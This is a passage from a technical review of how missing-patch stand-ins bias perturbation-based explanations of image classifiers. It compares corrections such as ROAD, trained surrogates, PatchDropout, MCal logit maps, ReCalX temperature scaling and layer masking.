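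Rong and colleagues checked both parts of the argument on CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on the masks alone, without pixel values, and it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 85 percent for a classifier trained on full images. Another small network, trained to tell filled pixels from original ones, made almost no errors when the fill was a constant colour. A retrained classifier could therefore easily have found the class information in the masks, but these results don't measure how much it relied on that information, since it also had the visible pixels.

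### A fill that is harder to detect

To hide the holes, Rong and colleagues replace each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours get a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If some neighbours are missing too, the method finds all the missing values together by solving a system of linear equations. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the holes by checking whether pixels equal the mean of their neighbours.

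Their benchmark, ROAD ("remove and debias"), uses this noisy linear fill without retraining. It took 33 seconds to evaluate one attribution method on CIFAR-10, while ROAR took 65 minutes.

They judged the fill mainly by whether the two removal orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, ranked eight attribution methods the same way. The table gives the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

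| Dataset and procedure | Constant fill | Noisy linear fill |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, retrained | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-10, not retrained | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Food-101, retrained | −0.26 | 0.26 |
| Food-101, not retrained | 0.32 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR-10 the change is large, and with retraining the leak explains it well. Class information in the mask raises accuracy in both removal orders, which makes an attribution method look worse when the most relevant pixels are removed first and better when the least relevant are. The SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, whose masks gave the accuracy of almost 80 percent, fits this pattern. With the constant fill, it ranked worst of four related methods when the most relevant pixels were removed first and best in the reverse order. With the new fill, it ranked best in both.

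The leak is a weaker explanation for the results without retraining, because the original classifier had no chance to learn how the positions of removed patches relate to the class. Distortion from the constant fill probably caused much of the disagreement in those results, and a smoother fill reduces this distortion as well as the leak.

Results on Food-101, a dataset of larger photos of food, give much less support. Agreement improved with retraining but disappeared without it, and ROAD does not use retraining. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves lie close together on this dataset, so small differences can change the ranking. They also argue that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be good at finding irrelevant pixels but worse at finding relevant ones.

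The noisy linear fill may also work less well on whole patches. The detection test removed randomly scattered pixels from 32-by-32 images, so most missing pixels had a visible one nearby. In the middle of a missing 16-pixel patch, the nearest visible pixel is about eight pixels away. The fill there is a smooth blend with slight noise, which a network could probably learn to recognise.

### Solid holes and scattered holes

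The shape of the holes also affects ROAR results when it carries no class information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two kinds of random mask on photos of 200 bird species. A retrained classifier reached 71.0 percent accuracy with half of each image removed as scattered pixels, but only 28.2 percent with half removed as one random rectangle. Neighbouring pixels are similar, so scattered holes leave most of the evidence in place, while a rectangle can remove a whole bird.

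An attribution can therefore improve its ROAR score by becoming blurrier. Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which can't add information about the classifier. In 76 of 81 comparisons, smoothing lowered accuracy after retraining, which ROAR counts as an improvement. With ROAD, accuracy fell in 78 of 81, so the better fill doesn't remove the bias toward blurrier maps. This bias may also have contributed to the original ROAR results. Hooker and colleagues found that two methods, VarGrad and a squared version of SmoothGrad, did far better than the rest, and noticed that both seemed to remove whole objects.

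Researchers still use ROAD, sometimes with other checks. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports ROAD scores for three ImageNet classifiers because ordinary deletion tests can leak information through the shape of the removed regions. It also reports how well the attribution maps locate the object, which can be tested without removing anything.

### A transformer without position vectors

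A vision transformer allows a more direct test, because one can take away its position vectors. Covert and colleagues removed between 1 and 182 patches from ImageNette photos, most important first, and measured accuracy in four ways:

- with the surrogate, which had trained on random masks
- with a separate classifier, also trained on random masks
- with a classifier retrained on the masked images, as in ROAR
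- with a classifier retrained in the same way but without position vectors.

ViT Shapley lowered accuracy fastest in both tests with random-mask training, but several other methods lowered it faster after ROAR-style retraining. When the group retrained without position vectors, ViT Shapley again lowered accuracy fastest, as long as only a few patches were missing.

Attention adds up contributions from all tokens regardless of their order, so without position vectors, shuffling the patches would not change the output. The retrained classifier can therefore no longer use the shape or location of the removed region. It can still count the blank patches, but every image has the same number of them at each step, so the count doesn't help identify the class.

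Taking away the position vectors restored ViT Shapley's lead, as one would expect if the positions of its removed patches had revealed the class. That shouldn't have happened if ViT Shapley had just ranked the wrong patches. The insertion results also fit, because a leak helps the attribution there, and ViT Shapley did best in all four versions. Covert and colleagues found the same pattern with ViT-Small.

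This evidence is indirect, and the researchers call a leak only the likely cause. Removing the position vectors also removes information about how the visible patches are arranged, which a model can legitimately use to identify the class. Losing that information could affect some attributions more than others. A classifier trained on the masks alone, like the one on CIFAR-10, would test for a leak more directly.

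The leak may have hurt ViT Shapley in particular because its masks could carry more information about the label. The group computed the masks for the true class of each image, including the test images, so the label influenced which patches were removed. ViT Shapley gives clearly different maps for different classes, whereas most of the competing methods gave similar maps whichever class they explained.

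### Dropped tokens leave visible gaps

Token dropping removes the black squares but doesn't hide the mask, because the remaining tokens keep their original position vectors.

A single attention step can pick this up. Let P be the sum of all 196 position vectors, and suppose the class token attends evenly to the remaining patches. Ignoring normalisation, the position part of what it receives is proportional to

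(P − sum of the missing position vectors) / (196 − number missing).

At a given step of a removal test, every image is missing the same number of patches, but which patches are missing can vary. A classifier retrained on images with patches removed could learn to link the positions of the missing patches to the class.

Dropping patches can make the mask easier to infer than filling them with black. On a brain scan, a black patch may be indistinguishable from the black background, while a dropped token always leaves an identifiable gap. *LibraGrad* (2024) recommends dropping tokens and keeping accurate positions for the rest, partly because painting a dark patch black hardly removes its content. This is a good reason to drop tokens when testing an unmodified classifier, which has learned no link between gaps and classes. In a ROAR-style test, the classifier is retrained and can learn that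 link, so the gaps make the leak worse.

### Random masks in training, chosen masks in use

Surrogates avoid learning the code because their training masks are random. If a mask is independent of the image and its label, then

p(class | visible patches, mask) = p(class | visible patches),

and there is nothing to gain from the shape of the holes. Given a photo with a bird-shaped gap, an ideal surrogate bases its prediction on the sky and the branch, as it would if the gap had arisen by chance. This is the best-effort prediction. Fine-tuning the surrogate on masks from an attribution would bring back ROAR's problem.

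The ideal may be hard to reach for masks that follow an object. A mask that covers exactly the 20 patches of a dog is one of about 10²⁷ possible masks of that size, and nearly all the others are scattered. Because the surrogate trains on random masks, it has to generalise from scattered masks to solid ones, and its errors may be larger there. The test by Covert and colleagues can't detect such errors, since its separate classifier was also trained on random masks.

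Even with a perfect surrogate, the choice of which patches to show can reveal the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a mask computed for the true label can make partial input predict that label better than the full input does. Suppose photos that show both a dog and a cat are labeled "dog" half the time and "cat" half the time. An explanation computed for the true label keeps that animal's patches and hides the other's, and the surrogate then gives the true label a probability of 0.90, although the full photo supports only 0.50.

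They also prove that this can't happen on average when the mask doesn't depend on the true label. If the explanation is always for the predicted class, say "dog", the surrogate gives the true class a probability of 0.90 half the time and 0.10 the other half. The average log probability is then −1.20, lower than the −0.69 for the full photo.

Covert and colleagues' insertion and deletion scores for ImageNette use the true class, so this effect could have inflated them. Any inflation is probably small, because the classifier is nearly always right on these ten classes. If a classifier is often wrong, explaining the predicted class is safer. Even then, a reader who is shown only the dog's patches may think the classifier was nearly certain of dog when it was evenly split between dog and cat.

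## Which corrections work, and what do they cost?

A classifier can learn to handle partial images through further training, which requires access to its weights and often produces a second model. A less demanding option is to correct the outputs without changing the classifier, but this can only use the evidence those outputs still contain.

### Training a surrogate

To train their surrogate, Covert and colleagues computed the original classifier's probabilities f(x) for each full training image, hid a random set of patches from a copy of the classifier, g, and adjusted g to reduce

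KL(f(x) ‖ g(visible patches)),

averaged over images and masks. The loss doesn't involve the correct labels, so unlabelled images are enough.

No copy can match the original every time, because photos that share the visible patches can have different full-image outputs. The copy has to give one answer for all of them, and the best answer is the average. To see why, split the loss for one photo into two sums over the classes k:

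Σ fₖ ln fₖ − Σ fₖ ln gₖ.

The first sum doesn't depend on g. In the second, g is the same for every photo that shares the visible patches, so averaging over those photos gives

−Σ E[fₖ | visible patches] ln gₖ.

The expression −Σ aₖ ln gₖ, where the aₖ add up to one, is lowest when gₖ = aₖ for every class. The ideal copy therefore outputs E[f(x) | visible patches], which is the best-effort prediction. In the dog photo with the owner hidden, the original model assigns the breed a probability of 0.90 in 80 percent of the matching photos and 0.70 in the rest, which averages 0.86. With all other classes combined into one, this part of the loss is lowest, at 0.405, when the copy outputs 0.86 for the breed. It rises to 0.413 if the copy outputs 0.90 and to 0.568 if it outputs 0.60.

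For each mask, Covert and colleagues chose the number of visible patches uniformly from 0 to 196, then picked that many patches at random. According to *FW-Shapley* (2025), which uses the same loss, the choice of mask distribution doesn't change the optimum. That is true if every mask has some chance of being drawn, the masks don't depend on the image, and training reaches the optimum. A training run covers only a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁹⁶ possible masks, so the surrogate will probably be most accurate on the kinds of mask it saw most often.

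The original classifiers took 25 epochs (passes through the training data) to train, and the surrogates took another 50. *Gnothi Seauton* (2024) describes a version that freezes the classifier and trains a small network beside it. Each block of this side network receives a compressed copy of the features from the matching block of the classifier, for example 96 numbers per token instead of 768. For a ViT-Base on ImageNette, this reduced trained parameters from 85.8 million to 2.2 million and memory from 1,312 to 364 megabytes.

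On masked images, the side network was 99.6 percent accurate and the full surrogate 99.4 percent. The original classifier also scored 99.4 percent, but on full images. No model can classify an empty image, so the masks must have left plenty of useful information visible, and these scores are weak evidence about harder cases.

### Does a surrogate explain a different model?

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2023), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, object that a retrained model is "only a surrogate" and may not help much in interpreting the original. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the surrogate may compute its answer differently even when both models agree on the full image.

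*FW-Shapley* responds that the surrogate measures how much the original model relies on the information in each set of features. Because the surrogate trains on the original's outputs instead of the correct labels, it also learns the original's mistakes. If the original labels every dog in snow a husky, the surrogate will favour "husky" when the visible patches show snow and part of a dog, and the snow will get a large attribution. A copy retrained on the correct labels would learn not to rely on the snow, so the explanation would no longer reveal the original's mistake.

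This reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which patches the original's computation uses. Even an ideal surrogate returns the best-effort prediction, so it can credit a patch that the original doesn't use, such as a leash below a dog's hidden head. A surrogate can show what information the original's output depends on, provided it has learned the original's behaviour well. One can check this on full images, where the two outputs should be identical, and the check is important because only one training mask in 197 leaves the whole image visible.

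### Training with missing patches from the start

The objection doesn't apply if the classifier in use was itself trained on partial images, because no second model is needed. Covert and colleagues show that a classifier trained on correct labels and random masks would ideally output p(class | visible patches). The derivation is the same as for the surrogate, except that the correct label replaces the original classifier's output.

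*PatchDropout* (Liu, Matsoukas and colleagues, 2022) proposed this kind of training mainly to save computation. The method drops a random share of the tokens during training, and the trained model classifies complete images. The table shows the results for DeiT-B on ImageNet.

| Patches kept in training | Accuracy on full images | Computation per image in training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83.17% | 1 |
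| 50% | 83.00% | 0.50 |
| 20% | 80.13% | 0.20 |
| 10% | 75.89% | 0.10 |

Training on half the patches halves the computation and lowers accuracy by 0.17 percentage points. Varying the share of patches kept at random between 50 and 100 percent raised accuracy slightly, to 83.32 percent. These models started from pre-trained weights, so the savings apply to the last stage of training. For models trained from random weights on a set of mammograms, keeping half the patches did not lower the score, but keeping a quarter lowered it by 0.9 points.

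Models trained this way also did better on partial images than a model trained only on complete ones. But Liu and colleagues tested each model at the removal rate used in its training, while KernelSHAP needs a single model that works at every rate. Varying the number of visible patches from none to all during training, as Covert and colleagues did for their surrogates, would make more sense for explanations.

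The group also compared several ways of choosing which patches to keep. On CIFAR-100, the choice made little difference to accuracy when a quarter of the patches were kept. For Swin, which computes attention within small windows, they kept random rows and columns in each window so that the remaining tokens still formed a grid. Keeping half the patches this way lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one percentage point. These comparisons measured accuracy on complete images, so they don't show that a model trained on one kind of mask can handle any other.

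### Correcting the logits

Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged and correct its logits. Their method, MCal, replaces the logits z with

Wz + b,

where W is a matrix with one row and one column per class and b is a list of constants, one per class. With the four classes of the brain scans, that makes only 20 parameters. They fit the map in three steps:

1. Run the classifier on a full image and record its top class c.
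2. Remove random patches, run the classifier again and record the logits z.
3. Adjust W and b so that the corrected output for the partial image gives class c a high probability.

If wₖ is row k of W, the loss for one image is

ln Σ exp(wₖ·z + bₖ) − (w_c·z + b_c).

The first term is convex in W and b and the second is linear, so the loss is convex and training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training can therefore get arbitrarily close to the lowest loss an affine map can reach on the training data, but an affine map may not be enough to fix the problem.

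The bias depends on how many patches are missing, so the group fits a separate map for each of sixteen removal rates and applies the one whose rate is closest to the image's. Fitting a map takes at most five seconds once the logits are available. The table compares the resulting class skew with that of the models fine-tuned on partial images.

| Dataset | Black patches, no correction | Fine-tuned model | MCal |
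|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert | 0.170 | 0.0267 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis | 0.187 | 0.0219 | 0.0043 |

MCal removes between 94 and 98 percent of the skew and beats fine-tuning on two of the three datasets. The comparison isn't quite even, because MCal has a separate map for each rate, while the fine-tuned model uses one set of weights for all rates and was trained with about half the patches missing. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal map for all rates usually does worse than fine-tuning, so much of MCal's advantage seems to come from having a separate map for each rate.

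On the brain scans, MCal also kept or improved accuracy at every removal rate. The paper doesn't compare this with the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so we don't know how much more evidence fine-tuning could have recovered.

MCal's training target also differs from the surrogate's, because it includes only the original model's top class and not its confidence. In the dog photo, the top class is the breed whether a person or a cushion fills the gap, so MCal's ideal output is 1, while the best-effort prediction is 0.86. With no patches missing, the recorded class always has the largest logit, so the loss keeps falling as W makes the logits larger. MCal can therefore restore the right class and still make the model overconfident. Training on the original model's full probabilities would avoid this, and the loss would still be convex.

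### What the correction does to LIME and SHAP

Sridhar and colleagues tested explanations on the brain scans, using a single map for all removal rates. They measured how much the probability of the predicted class drops when only the top-ranked patches remain (sufficiency) and when those patches are removed (sensitivity). With MCal, both drops were smaller for both LIME and SHAP. They interpret the smaller sufficiency drop as a sign of a better ranking and the smaller sensitivity drop as a sign of a more robust model.

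Both results could occur without any change in the ranking. Suppose the model gives "tumor" a probability of 0.95 on the original image, and the table shows the results for the same 20 patches before and after a correction that raises the score of every partial image.

| | Only the top 20 patches | Without the top 20 | Sufficiency | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
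| Corrected | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A comparison with random rankings on the same corrected model would help separate the two explanations. In a few selected scans, LIME also gave less importance to border patches after the correction. This is a good sign because tumours are unlikely to be there, but the examples don't show how often it happens.

If the explanation method uses logits as scores, one can work out exactly what a single map does. LIME's weights and Shapley values are both linear in the scores, and a constant added to every score has no effect on them. After the correction, the attribution of patch i for class k is therefore

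Σ Wₖⱼ × (attribution of patch i for class j before the correction),

where the sum runs over the classes j. The constants b have disappeared. A map could thus remove class skew by shifting every prediction towards "tumor" and leave all the attributions exactly as they were. The constants do matter when the scores are probabilities, because the softmax isn't linear, or when each removal rate has its own map. Still, a large fall in class skew doesn't guarantee an equally large improvement in the explanations.

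### Is the bias superficial?

Because such a simple map works, Sridhar and colleagues argue that missingness bias is often a "superficial artifact" of the output that can be corrected without retraining. Their accuracy results give this some support, because MCal could not improve accuracy unless the logits still contained useful evidence. If a partial scan with a visible tumour and one without a tumour produced identical logits, no map could separate them.

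The evidence for images comes from one type of vision transformer and three medical datasets with few classes. On ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, W and b would have 1,000² + 1,000 = 1,001,000 parameters, and sixteen removal rates would each need a separate map of this size. The group warns that large maps can overfit and suggests penalizing the parameters or using a diagonal W, which rescales each logit separately.

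The MCal paper's results for a diagonal map, known as vector scaling, are discouraging. Vector scaling raised the skew from 0.118 to 0.127 on the brain scans and from 0.170 to 0.202 on CheXpert, and lowered it from 0.187 to 0.166 on BreakHis. It was included as an existing calibration method and may have been fitted differently from MCal, so this isn't a clean test of the diagonal form. Still, these results give no reason to expect a diagonal map to work on ImageNet.

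Ordinary calibration, which corrects a model's confidence on complete inputs, has the same difficulty. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) notes that full matrices can overfit badly. It puts separate penalties on the diagonal entries, the other entries and the constants, so the map stays close to a simple rescaling when data are scarce. This might help MCal too, but *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, left matrix methods out of its ImageNet tests because fitting about a million parameters was too slow.

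It is therefore plausible that the bias is superficial for the brain scans, but this claim is untested on problems with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet. ImageNet would be a harder test because a ResNet-50 that labels a flatworm "crossword puzzle" may have lost much of the evidence for "flatworm" before it computes the logits.

### Random masks and salience orders

A map fitted on random masks may give the wrong correction when patches are removed in order of salience. MCal's correction depends only on the logits and the removal rate, but the right correction for the same logits can differ between removal orders.

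Suppose half the scans in a set of 100 show a tumour, and half the patches in each scan are removed at random. One pattern of logits appears in 30 scans with a tumour and 10 without, so a good map turns it into a tumour probability of 0.75. If the most salient patches are removed first instead, every tumour is hidden. The same pattern might then appear in 40 scans with a tumour and 40 without, so the right probability would be 0.50, but the map would still return 0.75. If the least salient patches are removed first, the tumours stay visible, and the pattern might come almost entirely from healthy scans.

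A surrogate also trains on random masks, but it processes the visible patches and their positions, so its correction can vary even when the removal rate is the same.

Sridhar and colleagues applied a map fitted on random masks to patches chosen by an attribution method in only one experiment, the LIME and SHAP test on the brain scans. The scores improved, but a general rise in confidence could explain the improvement. Fitting a new map for each removal order might help, but the masks would then depend on the image and could leak information about its class.

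### Correcting the confidence

In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) prove that poor calibration on partial images distorts how important a set of patches appears to be. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with a probability of 0.80 are correct.

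They measure the importance of a set S by how much the average cross-entropy loss falls when the patches in S are visible, compared with an image in which everything is missing. If Y is the correct class and f(S) is the output with only S visible, this fall is

KL(P(Y) ‖ f(∅)) + I(f(S); Y) − CE(S).

The first term is the stand-in's error on the empty image, where an ideal model would return the class frequencies P(Y). The second is the information the output carries about the class. The third, CE(S), is the calibration error, the average KL divergence between the true class probabilities for a given output and the output itself.

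For example, suppose half the scans show a tumour and the model returns 0.50 for an empty scan. With the patches in S visible, it predicts each class equally often and is right 80 percent of the time. The output then carries 0.193 nats of information about the class. If the model reports a confidence of 0.95 instead of 0.80, the calibration error is 0.140 nats, and S appears to be worth only 0.053 nats, almost three quarters less than it would with calibrated confidence.

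A second theorem covers the explanation of a single image. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared difference per patch between the actual attributions and those of a perfectly calibrated model is at most

2 × (largest calibration error) + √(8 ln(1/δ)).

This limit is too loose to be useful. At 95 percent confidence, the second term is about 4.9 even if the calibration error is zero. Shapley values computed from probabilities lie between −1 and 1, so a squared difference cannot exceed 4. The first theorem is the better argument for correcting calibration, but it concerns the average over a dataset rather than individual explanations.

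The group's correction, ReCalX, divides the logits by a number called the temperature. A higher temperature makes the model less confident. ReCalX uses a separate temperature for each range of removal rates, and the benefit levels off at about ten ranges. To fit the temperatures, the researchers took 200 labelled images and made ten partial versions of each for every range.

The table shows the largest calibration error at any removal rate on ImageNet. Ordinary temperature scaling uses one temperature, fitted on complete images. SigLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

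| Model and fill | No correction | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, zero | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| ViT, blur | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.007 |
| SigLIP, zero | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |
| SigLIP, blur | 0.055 | 0.025 | 0.010 |

ReCalX works with 1,000 classes because it needs only one parameter per range. Ordinary temperature scaling worsened the ViT's calibration, so a model that is well calibrated on complete images can still be badly calibrated on partial ones.

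ReCalX also made explanations more stable when the researchers changed the image very slightly. For the ViT with a zero fill, the average change fell from 1.50 to 1.16 for LIME and from 1.40 to 1.28 for KernelSHAP. Stability doesn't show that the explanations are correct, however. Decker and colleagues ran a remove-and-retrain test of the corrected rankings, but only on tabular data, so there is no such result for images. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three features raised the loss by 33 percent with ReCalX's ranking and by 24 percent with the original ranking.

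### Why rescaling can't undo a flip

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes their order, so the top class stays the same, and so do flip rate, class skew, class entropy and accuracy.

Suppose black patches change a model's logits for a scan with a visible tumor to 0 for "tumor" and 1 for "healthy". The model then gives "healthy" a probability of 0.73. A temperature of 2 lowers this to 0.62, and higher temperatures bring it closer to 0.50, but "healthy" always remains the more likely class. MCal can add 2 to the "tumor" logit, which changes the prediction to "tumor".

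Sridhar and colleagues tested temperature scaling, which left the skew almost unchanged, for example at 0.116 instead of 0.118 on the brain scans. In theory the skew shouldn't have changed at all, so the small difference probably comes from different random masks or rounding.

Decker and colleagues see the fixed order as an advantage because the corrected model makes the same predictions as the original. This makes sense for complete images, but on partial images the stand-in may have distorted those predictions. In their first theorem, ReCalX reduces the calibration error but doesn't change the information term. For example, a model that returned 0.50 for every partial scan, whether or not a tumour was visible, could be perfectly calibrated but useless for explanations.

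### Masking every layer of a convolutional network

The layer masking method of Balasubramanian and Feizi gives convolutional networks something close to token dropping, without retraining. The network carries a mask through every layer with the image. Before each convolution, the method erases the hidden region and fills a narrow strip along its border with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so the filters don't respond to an artificial edge. The final averaging step includes only the visible positions.

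The table shows the average accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet as 16-pixel patches disappear, measured as the area under the accuracy curve.

| Removal order | Black | Grey | Layer masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.181 | 0.240 | 0.577 |
| Most salient first | 0.340 | 0.374 | 0.484 |
| Least salient first | 0.582 | 0.621 | 0.703 |

With black or grey patches, random removal does more damage than removing the most salient patches first. With layer masking, removing the most salient patches first does more damage, as one would expect if the loss of evidence now matters more than the pattern of holes. Most of layer masking's gain over grey patches depends on the strip along the edge. Averaged over several removal orders and region shapes, the score was 0.440 with grey, 0.450 with layer masking that used zeros at the edge, and 0.560 with the full method.

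Layer masking also improved LIME's explanations. After the researchers greyed out the 20 patches that LIME ranked highest, accuracy was 70.1 percent when LIME had used black patches and 33.4 percent when it had used layer masking. The test used grey for both, so layer masking's advantage didn't come from using the same stand-in as the test. DeiT models still kept more accuracy than ResNet-50 did with layer masking, but their training also differed.

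### Comparing the corrections

When a vision transformer's weights are available, a surrogate is the most complete correction because it can repair both the predicted class and the confidence. MCal is worth trying when only the logits are available and there are few classes. ReCalX is suitable when the predicted classes are sound but the confidence isn't.

| Correction | Access needed | Compute | What it repairs | What is left |
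|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | Weights and unlabelled images | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs in the original study | Class and confidence across removal rates | Possible differences from the original model; errors on unfamiliar masks |
| Side-network surrogate | Weights, internal features and unlabelled images | About 28 percent of the surrogate's memory | Same aim as the full surrogate | Same limits; little evidence on heavily masked images |
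| Random patch dropout | Control over training and labelled images | Less than ordinary training | Unfamiliarity with missing patches | Removal rates not used in training; no help for a finished model |
| MCal | Logits for full and partial images | Seconds per map, plus runs of the classifier | Most class skew on three medical datasets | Evidence missing from the logits; overconfidence; other removal orders; many classes |
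| ReCalX | Logits and a few hundred labelled images | Ten partial versions of each image per range of removal rates | Confidence on partial images | Flips, class skew and lost evidence |
| Layer masking | Weights and layers of a convolutional network | No training, some extra work in each layer | Much of the accuracy lost to black or grey patches | Some remaining distortion; needs adapting to each architecture |
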